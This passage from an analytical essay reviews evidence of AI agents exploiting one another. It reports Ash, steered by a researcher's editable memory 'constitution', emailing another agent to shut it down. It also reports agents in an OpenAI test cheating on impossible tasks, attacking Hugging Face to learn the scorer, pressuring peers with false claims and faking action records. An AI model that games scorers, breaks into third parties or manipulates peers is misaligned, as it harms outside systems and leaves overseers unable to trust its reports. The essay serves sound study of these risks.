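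Some attacks failed. A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and to have lost the owner's accounts to an impostor. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen, and a thief would have given the same reassurance as the owner. Their refusal therefore isn't good evidence that they could recognise a real theft.

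The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the study doesn't record every failed attempt. It also can't show which model is safer, because the agents using Kimi (Ash and Jarvis) faced different attacks from those using Claude (Doug and Mira). When a researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used the same model.

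### One agent influencing another

Ash also tried to exploit other agents, but at a researcher's prompting. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added rules requiring Ash to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused to act on the document about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the rules until Ash complied.

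Ash then sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux to try to shut it down. Ash also shared the document with Jarvis without being asked, so the person who edited the document could reach a second agent through the first.

The constitution changed Ash's behavior, but it is less clear whether it changed its preferences. Ash's refusals suggest that its earlier aims still had some influence. The researchers could have tested whether the change would last without the constitution by removing the link and offering Ash the same choices again.

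Doug's influence on Mira was benign. After the file request, the two agents shared what they knew, and Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. This looks like honest persuasion. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, however, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

### Shared goals in the Hugging Face incident

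In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

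The agents acted against the wishes of their principal, OpenAI, and broke into a third party's computers. That alone doesn't mean any agent exploited another. The agents may have changed one another's goals, or may have coordinated because they already shared a goal.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents shared a goal. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, started looking for ways to cheat before they encountered one another, and found the message board as a result. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

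The timing fits this explanation too. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that there was a way in. This news could change their beliefs about how to reach their goal without changing the goal. One of the board's main coordinators apparently lost interest in the attack when the agents it had assigned found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs they had to hack. It would have had less reason to lose interest if attacking Hugging Face had become a goal in its own right.

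The 90% figure covers agents that were active on the board, and many of them had got there by looking for ways to cheat. It therefore doesn't show how persuasive the messages were, since an agent making honest progress on a feasible task might have responded differently.

Some agents pressured others. Coordinators appointed "recruiters" to find agents that had almost run out of budget and persuade them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing to lose, that the experiment would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent supposedly had nothing to lose because it had already seen its task's answer in a way that the scorer would detect and reject.

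This claim was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents had obtained their answers, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. An agent that ruined its run for the group may therefore have given up a pass, which was a loss if passing was its goal. This is the closest recorded case to one agent exploiting another, and it worked through a false belief. But the recruiter had probably made an honest mistake, because the agents generally believed that the scorer made this check.

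These agents may also have valued helping the group for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The messages appealed to an existing preference if that inclination came from training, whereas the agents changed one another's preferences if the board created it. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which favours training as the source, but the investigation did not cover what in training caused the behaviour.

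The agents may also have treated messages from their peers as instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. An agent that carries out any assignment it receives has a fault in its decision procedure, much like the buyer that copies its peers. Some messages also came from impostors, which is evidence of deception but not of who gained or lost by it. The agents eventually responded by signing their messages cryptographically.

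The record is unusually rich, with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. Many begin before the agent found the message board, so investigators can compare the agent's stated aims before and after contact. They can't rerun the events without the board, however, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues couldn't query.

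Wijk and colleagues also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These analysis agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The conclusions about motives are therefore less secure than the counts of messages. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of some of the agent's actions, because agents had experimented with faking the records. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler changes.

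### What stays out of the record

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

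Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything after the reports came out. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The July investigation did not cover either question.

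Most exploited principals have even less reason to publish. A firm may not notice that its purchasing agent is overpaying, and if it does, saying so publicly could attract more exploiters.

Even when investigators discover a case, they rarely know what the target preferred beforehand. An agent like Ash keeps its instructions in files, so an owner with old copies can see what an impostor changed. But the files contain the owner's instructions, which may differ from what the agent would have chosen. The Hugging Face transcripts are better evidence of an agent's preferences, although its written reasoning may not reveal all its motives.

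### Counting attacks on goals

The other paper titled *Agents of Chaos*, a review by Truong-Le and colleagues, puts each attack in one class based on the mechanism that made it work. It separately records details such as how the attack reached the agent, when it took effect, whether it persisted, and whether the evidence came from real use, a controlled test or theory.

Only 11 of its 284 attacks (about 4%) are in the class for manipulating goals, tasks and planning, and they come from four of the 98 sources. That class includes attacks on both what an agent pursues and how it plans, so not all 11 are attacks on preferences. Another 18 attacks depend on one agent influencing another.

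The true number of attacks that change an agent's goals could also be higher, because the review assigns each attack to only one class. If an attacker changes an agent's goals by planting text in its memory, the review may count this as memory poisoning. It would probably count Ash's constitution that way too. The AI agent traps taxonomy has a similar gap, with no class for changed preferences.

Identifying separate attacks was harder than classifying them. Two people independently coded the sources and found 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists. They agreed on the class for 79% of the shared attacks that both had classified, and a later review settled the differences. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their totals reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen.

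Confirmed cases of one AI agent exploiting another for its own or its principal's benefit are even harder to count. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the security of agents that make trades and payments. Its category of direct evidence combines confirmed incidents with experiments and proofs of concept, so the category's size doesn't show how many attacks have happened in real use. The paper also describes three of its 12 attack types as more speculative because fewer works directly support them.

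Agents already have opportunities to exploit one another. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in trades between agents on one platform, made without verification or a third party to hold the money until delivery. Few cases of exploitation have been confirmed, which could mean that agents seldom exploit each other in such trades or that nobody has checked.
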